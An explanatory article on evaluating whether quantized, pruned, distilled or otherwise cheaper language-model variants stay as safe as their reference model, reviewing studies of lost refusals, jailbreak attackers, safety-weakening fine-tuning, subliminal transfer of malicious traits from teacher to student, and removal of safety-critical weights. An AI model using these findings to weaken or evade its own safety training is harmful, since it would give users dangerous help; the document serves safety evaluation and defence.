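# Showing that a cheaper AI model variant is as safe as its reference model

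## What a cheaper variant is and what "as safe" claims

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by passing numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a large model has tens or hundreds of billions of them. Holding the weights in memory and multiplying by them for every token uses electricity and costs money, so developers also offer versions that cost less to run. Some are compressed copies of an existing model, and others are smaller models released in the same family.

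Developers often run their full set of safety evaluations on only one model, the reference model. A cheaper variant is any model that costs less to run and is either derived from the reference model or offered alongside it by the same developer. Repeating every evaluation for each variant is expensive, so the developer can instead show that the variant is as safe as the reference model and then rely on the work already done, a step known as inheritance. How much of that work the developer can rely on depends first on how it made the variant.

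### Kinds of cheaper variant

Quantization means storing a model's weights or activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) with fewer bits. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 7 billion weights needs about 13 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, 7 GB at 8 bits and around 4 GB at 4 bits, which is small enough that a phone could run it. In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) list a 70-billion-weight model that shrinks from 140 GB to 35 GB at 4 bits. They also found that quantized large models generally beat smaller models kept at 16 bits, which is a good reason to compress a large model instead of serving a small one.

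A common 4-bit scheme rounds every weight to a whole multiple, from −7 to 7, of a step *s*. The step is the largest weight (ignoring its sign) divided by 7. For example, suppose a layer has two outputs, A and B, and three inputs with the values 1, 1 and 2. Its largest weight is 0.70, so the step is 0.10.

| Output | Original weights | Original result | Rounded weights | Rounded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
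| A | 0.70, −0.34, 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.26, 0.17, 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70 |

No weight has changed by more than 0.04, yet B is now higher than A. If A were the score for opening with a refusal and B the score for opening with an answer, the rounded model would start to answer where the original would have refused. When the two scores are far apart, errors of this size don't change which is higher. A single very large weight makes rounding less accurate for the others. If the 0.70 were 7.0, the step would grow to 1.0 and the other five weights would all round to zero. Widely used methods such as GPTQ and AWQ reduce the error by giving priority to the weights that most affect the output.

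GPTQ and AWQ are post-training methods, meaning they round a finished model's weights without training it further. In quantization-aware training, the developer simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. The resulting model is often more accurate at very low precision, but the extra training changes its weights beyond the rounding itself and may not have included examples of refusing harmful requests.

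Pruning removes weights. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero and keeps the network's layout, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels or layers and leaves a smaller network. Developers often do some retraining after either kind to recover accuracy, as Maliakkal and colleagues describe.

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Some students are derived directly from the teacher. NVIDIA's Minitron models, for example, were made by cutting away half the depth or width of an 8-billion-weight Llama model and then training what remained. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compression methods, includes only distilled models of this kind. Other students begin as separately pretrained models and share no weights with the teacher. In both cases the student can copy only what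 the teacher does on the distillation texts, so if those texts contain few harmful requests, the student has few refusals to learn from.

A smaller sibling is a model that the developer trained separately and sells alongside the larger one. Developers release families of models whose main visible differences are price and speed. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a flagship, Sol, a lower-cost model, Terra, and a still cheaper one, Luna. Outsiders usually cannot tell how much training data or safety training such models share, or whether one was distilled from another.

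The last kind of variant keeps the same weights but changes how the developer serves the model. While generating text, a model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token at every layer to avoid recomputing them. In a long conversation, this attention cache (or KV cache) can take up more memory than anything else. Compressing the cache saves memory but, unlike caching itself, changes the model's computation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) studied caches stored at low precision, with the weights kept at 16 bits. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) examined methods that drop some of the earlier tokens from the cache, and reported that aggressive dropping can weaken safety training. A company can make such changes without appearing to release a new model.

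| Variant | Weights | Architecture | Training data | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized after training | Same, rounded | Same | Same | Same, carried by the rounded weights |
| Pruned | Those that survive, often retrained | Same or smaller | Same, plus any retraining data | Whatever survives in the remaining weights |
| Distilled, cut from the teacher | A starting point only | A reduced copy | The teacher's, then its outputs | Partly inherited, partly copied from outputs |
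| Distilled, separate student | None | May differ | The student's own, plus the teacher's outputs | Copied from outputs, or the student's own |
| Smaller sibling | None | Often undisclosed | Often undisclosed | Its own, perhaps to the same recipe |
| Changed serving | Same | Same | Same | Same, but running on altered intermediate numbers |

A model's name doesn't reliably show where it belongs in this table. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) describes new versions of Sol for ChatGPT, while the July versions stayed in use in the company's coding product, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two models at once. Anyone claiming equal safety therefore has to name the exact version, precision and serving set-up of both models being compared.

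### Safety cases, refusal rates and judges

The variant would inherit a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define this as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that the risks of deploying a system in a particular setting are acceptable. They trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, require a safety case to state the conditions under which it is valid, and swapping in a different model changes one of those conditions. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters, so the same variant can be part of two systems with very different safety cases.

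Much of the evidence about a language model's safety comes from its refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines. A model that declines 480 of 500 such requests has a refusal rate of 96% and a failure rate of 4%. Refusals of harmless requests need to be counted separately, since a model that refused everything would score 100%.

A person, a program that looks for stock phrases, or another language model has to judge whether each answer counts as a refusal. These judges make mistakes and disagree with each other. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, had a second model relabel 11,470 answers, and it agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. Changing the judge overturned none of the ten cases marked as dangerous, where refusals had fallen by 11 to 68 percentage points. Judge error could much more easily produce or hide a difference of one or two points.

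Refusals need to be measured directly because perplexity, the usual check on a compressed model, can miss changes in them. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. It averages over everything the model represents, while refusing may depend on a small part of it. Xu and colleagues found that with a 4-bit cache, the open model Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity rose by only 3%.

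### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A refusal rate reflects both a model's capabilities and its propensities, which compression can change separately. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, distinguish capabilities, roughly what a model would succeed at if it tried, from propensities, its behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may know how to help someone build a biological weapon and still decline to do so.

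Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) designed *PropensityBench* to isolate propensity. In each of 5,874 tasks, they gave a model two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful, that would achieve the same result, so lack of skill could not explain the choice. They then applied pressure, such as a deadline, and made the safe tool return errors. They found that propensity was largely independent of general capability. The propensity score of OpenAI's o4-mini, a cheaper sibling of o3, rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tools had innocent-sounding names, while o3 had the lowest propensity of the four models the team singled out. These results show that siblings from one developer can differ in what they tend to do, but both are 2025 models, so the results don't establish how large the gap is in newer families.

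Developers now report on capability and propensity separately. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic states that the model is less capable than its Opus and Mythos models and so does not advance the company's capability frontier. Anthropic still assesses the model's alignment risk, the risk from what the model might tend to do, and rates it as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnets.

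The UK AI Security Institute, which tests safeguards alongside capabilities, describes them in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Some are trained into the model's weights, such as refusal training, which changes a propensity. Others operate outside the model or monitor it as it runs. The *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists content filters, classifiers and linear probes, which are small detectors attached to a model's internal activations. A filter that reads only text can be used with any variant, but a probe fitted to the reference model's activations will receive altered numbers from a quantized copy, and there is no reason to expect it to work at all on a separately trained sibling.

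Quantization might leave a model's knowledge of chemistry almost intact but weaken its refusals and disrupt a probe. Heavy pruning might destroy much of that knowledge along with the refusals. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities.

### Four meanings of "as safe"

A developer who announces that a variant is as safe as its reference model could be making at least four claims, each needing different evidence.

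The average claim is that the two models' failure rates on a fixed test set differ by no more than a margin, which is the largest worsening the developer declared acceptable before the test. This claim is the easiest to check, but it depends entirely on the mix of items in the test set.

The slice claim is that the variant is no worse on any predefined part of the test set, such as one language or one type of harm. An invented example with 1,000 harmful requests shows how the average claim can hold while this one fails:

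| Slice | Requests | Unsafe answers, reference model | Unsafe answers, cheaper variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 45 (5%) | 30 (3.3%) |
| Korean | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |

The totals are identical, but in Korean the variant fails four times as often as the reference. However, a variant that is no worse in every slice is also no worse on average, whatever the mix. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), for example, reports the safety of quantized models separately for English, Korean and Arabic. Testing this way leaves fewer items in each slice, and a weakness in a slice that nobody thought to define stays hidden.

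Both claims concern requests that someone wrote down in advance. The adversary claim is that the variant is no worse than the reference against an attacker who adapts to it, trying prompt after prompt on the variant and keeping what works. Testing this means comparing the best success rates an attacker can reach against each model with the same time and money. A list of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusal training) estimates these rates poorly, because people found those prompts by attacking other models. In the rounding example, the inputs on which B overtook A were harmless in the original layer, so searching the original would not have found them. If the variant's weights are public, the attacker can also retrain it, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for assessment against the capability a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning.

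The deployment claim is that the variant causes no more harm in actual use than the reference model. This also depends on everything around the model, including who uses it, which tools it has and which filters are applied. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for general-purpose AI, lists the number of users and the release strategy as sources of risk, alongside capabilities and propensities. Making a model cheaper affects both, because a low price attracts users and a small model can run on a phone, where the developer's filters don't reach.

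This claim can differ sharply from the others, as an example with invented figures shows. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the reference model complies with 200 (2%), and 180 of those answers (90%) are good enough to help. A filter on the developer's servers stops nine in ten of these, so 18 get through. The variant complies with 1,000 requests (10%), but it is less capable, and only 150 of its answers (15%) are good enough to help. On a phone with no filter, all 150 get through, about eight times as many as from the reference model. Behind the developer's filter, if it works equally well on the variant, only 15 get through. The deployment claim would then hold even though the variant complies with harmful requests five times as often.

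## How quantization, pruning and distillation change safety behaviour

Researchers usually measure how compression affects safety by giving a model the same harmful requests before and after compression and comparing how often it refuses. Their results conflict most about rounding a finished model's weights to about 4 bits, which is the most common case. Kadadekar (2026) found that this rounding could remove most of a small model's refusals, while Prasad and Pal (2026) found that it left safety unchanged or improved in seven of nine models.

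### Refusals lost while quality scores held

Kadadekar asked whether a developer who checked only a compressed model's output quality would notice a loss of safety. The study covers six open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights. Its matrix has one row for each combination of model and storage format, giving 51 rows for six baselines and 45 compressed copies.

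Of the compressed copies, 34 use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. GGUF's "k-quant" levels divide the weights into small blocks and use more bits for the parts of the model most sensitive to rounding. The level called Q5_K_M averages about 5.5 bits per weight, Q4_K_M 4.85, Q3_K_S 3.5 and Q2_K 2.5. The other 11 copies use AWQ or GPTQ at about 4 bits. AWQ rescales the weights that multiply large activations so that they lose less precision. GPTQ rounds a layer step by step and adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far.

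Every row went through the same tests. For quality, Kadadekar mainly used BERTScore, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer, on tasks such as summarising. The refusal rate came from about 220 harmful prompts, some direct and others wrapped in jailbreaks. A row counted as "hidden-danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while the refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine rows met this rule, and a tenth narrowly missed it because its quality fell by slightly more than 2 points.

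| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
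| Qwen 2.5 7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | GGUF Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The table lists seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies as hidden-danger rows, but only two of the 34 GGUF copies. When a language model judged the answers, no model's refusal rate moved by more than 2.7 points at Q5_K_M, while the largest changes were 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. Kadadekar calls Q5_K_M a "conservative review floor", meaning that a developer still has to check each model at that level. The number of bits can't explain the contrast, because Q3_K_S uses fewer bits than AWQ but did less damage to the 1B Llama model.

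Quality scores did not predict safety. Kadadekar paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways, and in every pairing the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. The 1B Llama model's large quality gains also need some caution, because Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026), from the research project behind Kadadekar's paper, attributes them to degenerate output that scores well on the automatic metrics. A person reading the answers might have noticed a problem that BERTScore did not detect.

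Kadadekar also built a cheap screen to decide which copies most need a full safety test. It rests on the observation that a well-trained model tends to open its refusals in the same few ways. The screen combines four measurements of how these openings change after compression:

- the share of refusals that begin with the commonest opening
- the share that begin with an opening used only once
- how evenly the refusals are spread over different openings
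- the average length of a refusal

The screen flagged all ten rows in the table above for full testing, using a cut-off that left 23 of the 45 compressed copies in a low-risk group. The share of one-off openings alone flagged nine of the ten. Kadadekar chose the measurements and cut-off using this same matrix, so the screen could do worse on other models. The paper advises recalibrating it before use elsewhere.

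### How the refusals were counted

The refusal losses in the table match scores that Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) gives for a pattern-matcher, a program that looks for about 15 stock phrases. If a model still refuses but words its refusals differently, the program will miss them and the model will look unsafe. At Q2_K, the pattern-matcher counted the 1B Llama model as refusing 36.8% of harmful prompts, while a language model judging the same task counted 97.7%. For Mistral 7B, Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) gives gaps of 64 to 71 points between the two methods at every GGUF level.

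Several of the losses shrink when the judge is a model instead of the pattern-matcher. The 1B Llama model under GPTQ loses 44 points instead of 68, and Phi-2 loses 28 instead of 55, but the 3B Llama model's losses hardly change. The losses in the table's three GGUF rows fall to 3.6, 3.7 and 8.4 points, so none would count as dangerous under the 10-point rule. Kadadekar found that two model judges largely agreed with each other, but that doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because the losses that put those rows in the table came from the pattern-matcher.

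Banterhearts used Qwen 2.5 7B to judge the two Llama models' GGUF answers and Gemma 3 12B to judge their AWQ and GPTQ answers, so some of the remaining loss in those models could come from a stricter judge.

The screen has a related weakness. When a copy rephrases its refusals, its openings change, and a program that looks for stock phrases counts those refusals as lost. Part of the link between changed openings and lost refusals is therefore an artifact of the measurement.

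Kadadekar limits the conclusions to models of about 7 billion weights or fewer, to single-turn prompts in English and to answers judged by other models, with no human check. The samples are also small. Banterhearts calculated that its refusal tests could reliably detect only changes of about 18 points or more, and Mistral lost less than that under both AWQ and GPTQ.

### A study that found little harm

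In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) varied both precision and temperature. Precision was the original 16 bits, 8 bits with GPTQ, or 4 bits with AWQ. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at 1.0 it samples in proportion to its computed probabilities.

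One study tested nine models from six families at six temperatures, in 161 configurations with about 2,000 answers each. A panel of six models judged the answers. At 4 bits, attack success (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) stayed level or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with and whose attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

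Temperature had a larger effect. In vulnerable models, the study's measure of instability in the safe-or-unsafe decision reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0, even where average attack success had changed little. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.0. Testing one answer per prompt can therefore give a misleading result for a model that samples its answers, compressed or not.

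Prasad and Pal also found that, in most cases, quantization and high temperature together were no worse than their separate effects would suggest. They conclude that 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for models with strong safety training.

### Why the two studies disagree

The method can explain only part of the disagreement, because both studies tested AWQ at 4 bits. It may matter more for GPTQ, which Prasad and Pal tested only at 8 bits. Kadadekar tested GPTQ at 4 bits, and it produced four of the nine hidden-danger rows, including the worst.

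Model size fits the evidence somewhat better. AWQ and GPTQ lowered refusal rates, as measured by the pattern-matcher, by 12 to 19 points in Kadadekar's two 7B models and by 21 to 68 points in the four smaller ones. The model that degraded most in Prasad and Pal's study was also small. However, six models from four families are too few to separate the effect of size from that of the family or its training.

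Before compression, the 1B Llama model in Kadadekar's worst case refused 93.6% of harmful prompts as scored by the pattern-matcher and 100% as scored by the model judge, so weak safety training does not explain the result. By Prasad and Pal's rule of thumb, the model should have been a good candidate for 4-bit storage.

The studies also used different judges, and a panel of six models would have recognised many of the reworded refusals that the pattern-matcher missed. But this difference can't explain the whole gap, since the 1B Llama model still lost 37 points under AWQ when a model was the judge. Calibration data, the sample text that a quantization method uses to decide how to round, might also explain some of the gap. Kadadekar used the default settings of two common software packages, and neither study compared different calibration texts.

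The most serious possible confound is the software that ran the models. Kadadekar's project ran the GGUF copies and their baselines in Ollama, but ran the AWQ and GPTQ copies in a different program, Transformers. Banterhearts acknowledges that it did not separate the effect of the format from that of the software.

Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026) compared two small Llama models and a small Qwen model across four serving set-ups. Moving from compressed GGUF copies in Ollama to 16-bit copies in other serving software lowered safety scores by 4 to 25 points, even though the 16-bit copies were more precise. Banterhearts traced the drop to differences in the chat template, the markers that show where a user's message begins and where the model's answer should start. Safety training teaches a model to refuse inside one particular template, so a different one can make refusals less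 reliable. Two serving programs that used the same kind of template gave nearly identical results.

Four of the seven AWQ and GPTQ copies in the table lost 12 to 23 points, which is within that range. The copies of the 1B Llama model and Phi-2 lost more, and a template alone probably doesn't explain their losses. To find out, someone would have to run the original 16-bit models in Transformers with the template used for the AWQ and GPTQ copies. For now, Kadadekar's results are good evidence that quality scores can miss a large loss of refusals in a complete set-up, but weaker evidence that rounding caused the loss.

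### Calibration data and bit width

Some quantization methods also train the model on sample data while compressing it, which can harm safety far more than the rounding does. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. AQLM adjusts a model after rounding it. LLM-QAT applies quantization-aware training to all the weights, and QLoRA trains a small set of weights added to a rounded model.

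Each method used one of three datasets of ten samples. The first held harmless conversations, the second contained no toxic instructions but taught the model to be compliant, and the third paired harmful requests with harmful answers. Before compression, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 0.3%.

| Method | Harmless samples | Indirectly harmful samples | Directly harmful samples |
|---|---|---|---|
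| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

Ten harmful samples were enough to undo most of the safety training. Harmless samples also weakened it, and most of the damage seen at 4 bits was already present at 8 bits, where rounding errors are much smaller. With harmless samples, AQLM gave 17.1% at 8 bits and 18.5% at 4, and LLM-QAT gave 15.1% and 16.9%. This suggests that the extra training did more harm than the rounding in that range. Below 4 bits, lower precision did further damage, with AQLM reaching 28.6% at 3 bits and 40.1% at 2.

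Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ, which does no such training. They attacked the models by changing the sampling settings, a known method, and report 42.4% attack success for the 4-bit Llama model. The uncompressed model scored 25.1% under the same settings, so quantization raised the rate by 17 points. Across six settings, 4-bit AWQ raised the rate by 5 to 17 points for Llama and by 6 to 8 points for Gemma. These increases are evidence against the idea that ordinary 4-bit rounding is harmless in 7B models. The settings alone had raised the uncompressed Llama model's rate from 0.3% to between 18% and 30%, which agrees with Prasad and Pal's finding that sampling can matter more than precision.

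The effect of rounding the attention cache also varies between models. Xu and colleagues tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. The precision at which refusals began to collapse differed by as much as four bits between model families, and they found no bit width that was safe for all of them. A developer therefore can't assume that a setting that is safe for one model will be safe for another.

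### Bias in open-ended answers

Refusal tests check whether a model declines a request in a short exchange. Tech Policy Press's *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* argues that quantization does the least damage in such exchanges and more in long, open-ended answers. In one example, a user asked in Russian for practical advice, without inviting any comparison between groups. The answer from a version of the model compressed to 1 bit included the claim that studies show women have more developed emotional intelligence on average.

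A multiple-choice bias test would not catch this, because the harm is in what the model added unprompted. It is less clear from the article whether bias increases steadily with compression, because the answer changed with the judge that scored the responses. One-bit storage is also far more aggressive compression than the 4 to 8 bits most people use.

### Pruning

Pruning appears to be riskier than quantization when it removes a large share of the weights. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong, Duan and colleagues applied five compression methods to three leading open models and scored the compressed versions on eight aspects of trustworthiness, such as fairness, privacy and resistance to misleading inputs. Quantizing a model to 4 bits roughly preserved its trustworthiness, while removing half its weights lowered it significantly.

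Smaller amounts of pruning can make a model safer. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) pruned Llama-2 Chat, Vicuna and Mistral models with Wanda, a method that removes the weights that contribute least to a layer's output on sample text. It then tested them on 225 harmful tasks placed inside jailbreak prompts. Moderate pruning made the models refuse more often without any retraining, and the models that were safest to begin with improved most.

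The two results are compatible, since they concern different amounts of pruning and different tests. But the way Wanda chooses weights suggests a risk in both. It scores weights using the activations that sample text produces, so if the text contains no harmful requests, a weight that matters only for refusals will score low. Retraining often follows pruning and adds to the risk, since the experiments with ten samples show that further training can weaken refusals even when all the data is harmless.

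### What a distilled student inherits

A student model learns few refusals if its training texts contain few harmful requests, as in a collection of worked mathematical solutions. If the student had already been trained for safety, training it on such texts can also weaken the effect of that earlier training.

Distillation can make a model less safe. DeepSeek trained several smaller Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples prepared with the help of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. This improved the smaller models' reasoning, but in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that a distilled model was less safe than the safety-trained model it had started from.

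A student can also pick up traits that no reader could find in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then trained a student on the sequences. The student started as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

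The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. One teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure computer code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output and trained students on the rest. These students gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with below 1% for students of a normal teacher.

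The effect depended on the teacher and student being trained from the same starting weights. When the two came from different base models, the trait generally did not transfer. The authors proved a result that helps explain why. In a simplified version, suppose the student has the starting weights and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change *d*. On any input, the outputs of the two models then differ by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how each output responds to each weight. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of *JᵀJd*. The component of this step along *d* is proportional to |*Jd*|², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. If the student started from unrelated weights, *d* would no longer describe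 the difference between the two models, and the argument would fail.

Later work suggests that the effect is easy to disrupt. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traces most of it to a few "divergence tokens", the points in the data where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly prevented the transfer, and so did small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts.

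The student's origin therefore matters for a cheaper variant. A student cut from its teacher's weights is closer to meeting the shared-origin condition than one pretrained separately, although the main experiments used whole copies of a model, not pruned ones. Filtering the distillation data for harmful text gives less assurance in that case, because the trait can pass to the student through data with no harmful meaning to detect. The proof applies to good traits as well as bad ones, so a shared origin could also help a student inherit its teacher's caution. But the experiments tested traits that researchers had deliberately given to a teacher, so they don't show how much hidden transfer occurs in ordinary distillation.

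### Proposed causes

One explanation is that refusing depends on a small part of the network, which compression can damage while leaving most abilities intact. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues identified weights in Llama-2 chat models, about 3% of the total, that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for general ability. Removing these weights largely destroyed the models' safety but barely changed their usefulness.

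That experiment shows that targeted damage to a few weights is enough, but ordinary compression doesn't target them. Kadadekar tested whether rounding damages them anyway. In each layer the study examined, it marked the 5% of neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. AWQ and GPTQ introduced 1.39 times as much error into these neurons as into the others, which is consistent with that idea. However, the extra error was just as large in the copies that kept their refusals as in those that lost them, so it can't fully explain the loss.

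Chen and colleagues also found evidence against a very small safety region when they repaired a damaged 4-bit Llama model. They ranked its weights by importance for safety and retrained only the top part of the ranking. Retraining the top 60% of weights reduced attack success to 1.8%, almost as low as retraining all of them. When they retrained only the top 20%, attack success was still 13.9%. Perhaps changing a few weights is enough to break refusals, but many have to be retrained to restore them.

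Another explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model without safety training will usually go on to refuse if someone starts its answer with a refusal, and that a safety-trained model will often comply if someone starts its answer with an agreement. So a small rounding error that changes the first word can change the entire answer, as in the example with outputs A and B above.

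Kadadekar's evidence on this is mixed. The copies that lost the most refusals tended to have less uniform openings. But a direct measurement of how widely each model spread its probability over possible first tokens did not separate dangerous copies from harmless ones. This is a weak test of the idea, since the spread would not change if a model switched from a confident refusal to a confident agreement.

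Kadadekar's remaining two probes also failed. One used the finding in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) that refusing corresponds to one direction in a model's activations. This direction was nearly the same in every quantized copy as in the original (cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical), even though some copies had stopped refusing. Cosine similarity ignores length, though, so harmful requests could have activated the direction too weakly to cause a refusal. The other probe looked for changes in the models' confidence and found no pattern. All four probes covered only 17 models and copies, so they could have missed any difference that wasn't large.

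Extra training during compression is the best-supported cause of lost refusals, because when Chen and colleagues changed the training data, the attack success rate changed too. Rounding alone may weaken refusals because they depend on a small number of weights or on the first few tokens of the response. Both explanations are plausible and could be true together, but we can't yet use either to predict which compressed model will lose its refusals.

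### Repairing a compressed model

Chen and colleagues designed Q-resafe to restore the safety behaviour that compression removed. It gives the same prompts to the original model and the compressed copy, then trains the copy to prefer the original's answers to its own. To protect the copy's other abilities, it changes only the weights that matter most for safety, and it updates this selection during training. On the 4-bit Llama model, this took 1.2 hours of GPU time.

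For AWQ, a simpler version without any training keeps the important weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest. This brought attack success to within about a point of the uncompressed model's under most of the sampling settings tested. The 2026 paper that tested English, Korean and Arabic proposes critical-weight protection, which works on a similar principle. Both methods use some of the memory that compression saved.

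Repair worked less well under harder conditions. When the data included directly harmful samples, attack success for the repaired Llama model was still 13.6 points higher than for the original. When the model was quantized to 2 bits, attack success after repair was 12.4% even with harmless data, compared with 0.3% before compression.

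## Running the same safety tests on both models

A regression is a fault in which a new version of a program breaks something that used to work, and software engineers look for regressions by running the same tests on the old and new versions. A behavioural regression suite does this for language models. The developer gives the reference model and the cheaper variant the same requests, labels each answer safe or unsafe, and compares the two labels for each request. This paired evaluation can support the average and slice claims, but not the adversary claim.

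### Building the suite

The developer first fixes the set of test requests, so that nobody can add or drop any after seeing the variant's answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building a small set that covers a product's main uses and the failures of earlier versions, and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. Each rerun checks whether an answer breaks a rule, for example by weakening a refusal, rather than whether its wording has changed, since two models can word the same safe answer differently.

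The developer then divides the items into slices:

| Slice | Example of an item | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm type | A single request for help with fraud or a weapon | The model helps |
| Language | The same request in English and in Korean | The model helps in either language |
| Multi-turn conversation | A harmful request that emerges over five messages | The model helps by the fifth message |
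| Agent task | An instruction to tidy a mailbox, using a tool that can delete | The model deletes mail it was told to keep |
| Harmless request | A question about how to kill a computer process | The model refuses |

The comparison needs separate results for each language because safety training often carries over poorly from one language to another. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared prompts in ten African languages with their English translations and found that models refused more of the unsafe prompts in English. The comparison also needs separate results for harmless requests. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) tested 50 quantized configurations and found that 26 gave fewer biased answers than the uncompressed models, but 20 of those also declined more questions that they should have answered.

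Conversations and agent tasks are harder to pair because the two models' inputs diverge after the first reply. The developer can keep the inputs identical by replaying the reference model's earlier replies to both models. Alternatively, the developer can let each model continue its own conversation, which is closer to actual use and lets small errors build up.

The scoring rules, including the judge's exact version and instructions, also need to be set before testing, because a single rule can change the results substantially. In *The Instability of Safety*, each answer was labelled a refusal, a partial answer or compliance, and 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once when the same model answered them under 20 sampling settings. Counting partial answers as refusals reduced this to 11.4%. It also helps to record separately whether the model refused and whether its answer was unsafe. *Who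 Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language test of four large models, found that the models ranked differently by refusal rate than by rate of unsafe answers.

Both models should be tested in the configuration that users will get, with the same precision, chat template, temperature, tools, filters and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as in deployment. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that system prompts mainly change how readily a model refuses any request, and have less effect on how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Testing with the wrong system prompt can therefore misstate how often a model refuses both harmful and harmless requests. If the two models will run in different serving software, the reference model should also be tested in the variant's software, a comparison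 missing from Kadadekar's study.

The developer should store every prompt and full answer, along with the model version and settings. If the judge later turns out to be faulty, the developer can then use a better judge to rescore the stored answers from both models.

Finally, the developer writes down the release rule before running any tests. For example, the variant might ship only if no slice worsens by more than the margin. The next section, on statistical tests, covers how large that margin should be. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives stricter examples for generated code, such as zero security violations. A zero-failure rule is simple, but a model that samples its answers can break it by chance, and the reference model might not pass it either.

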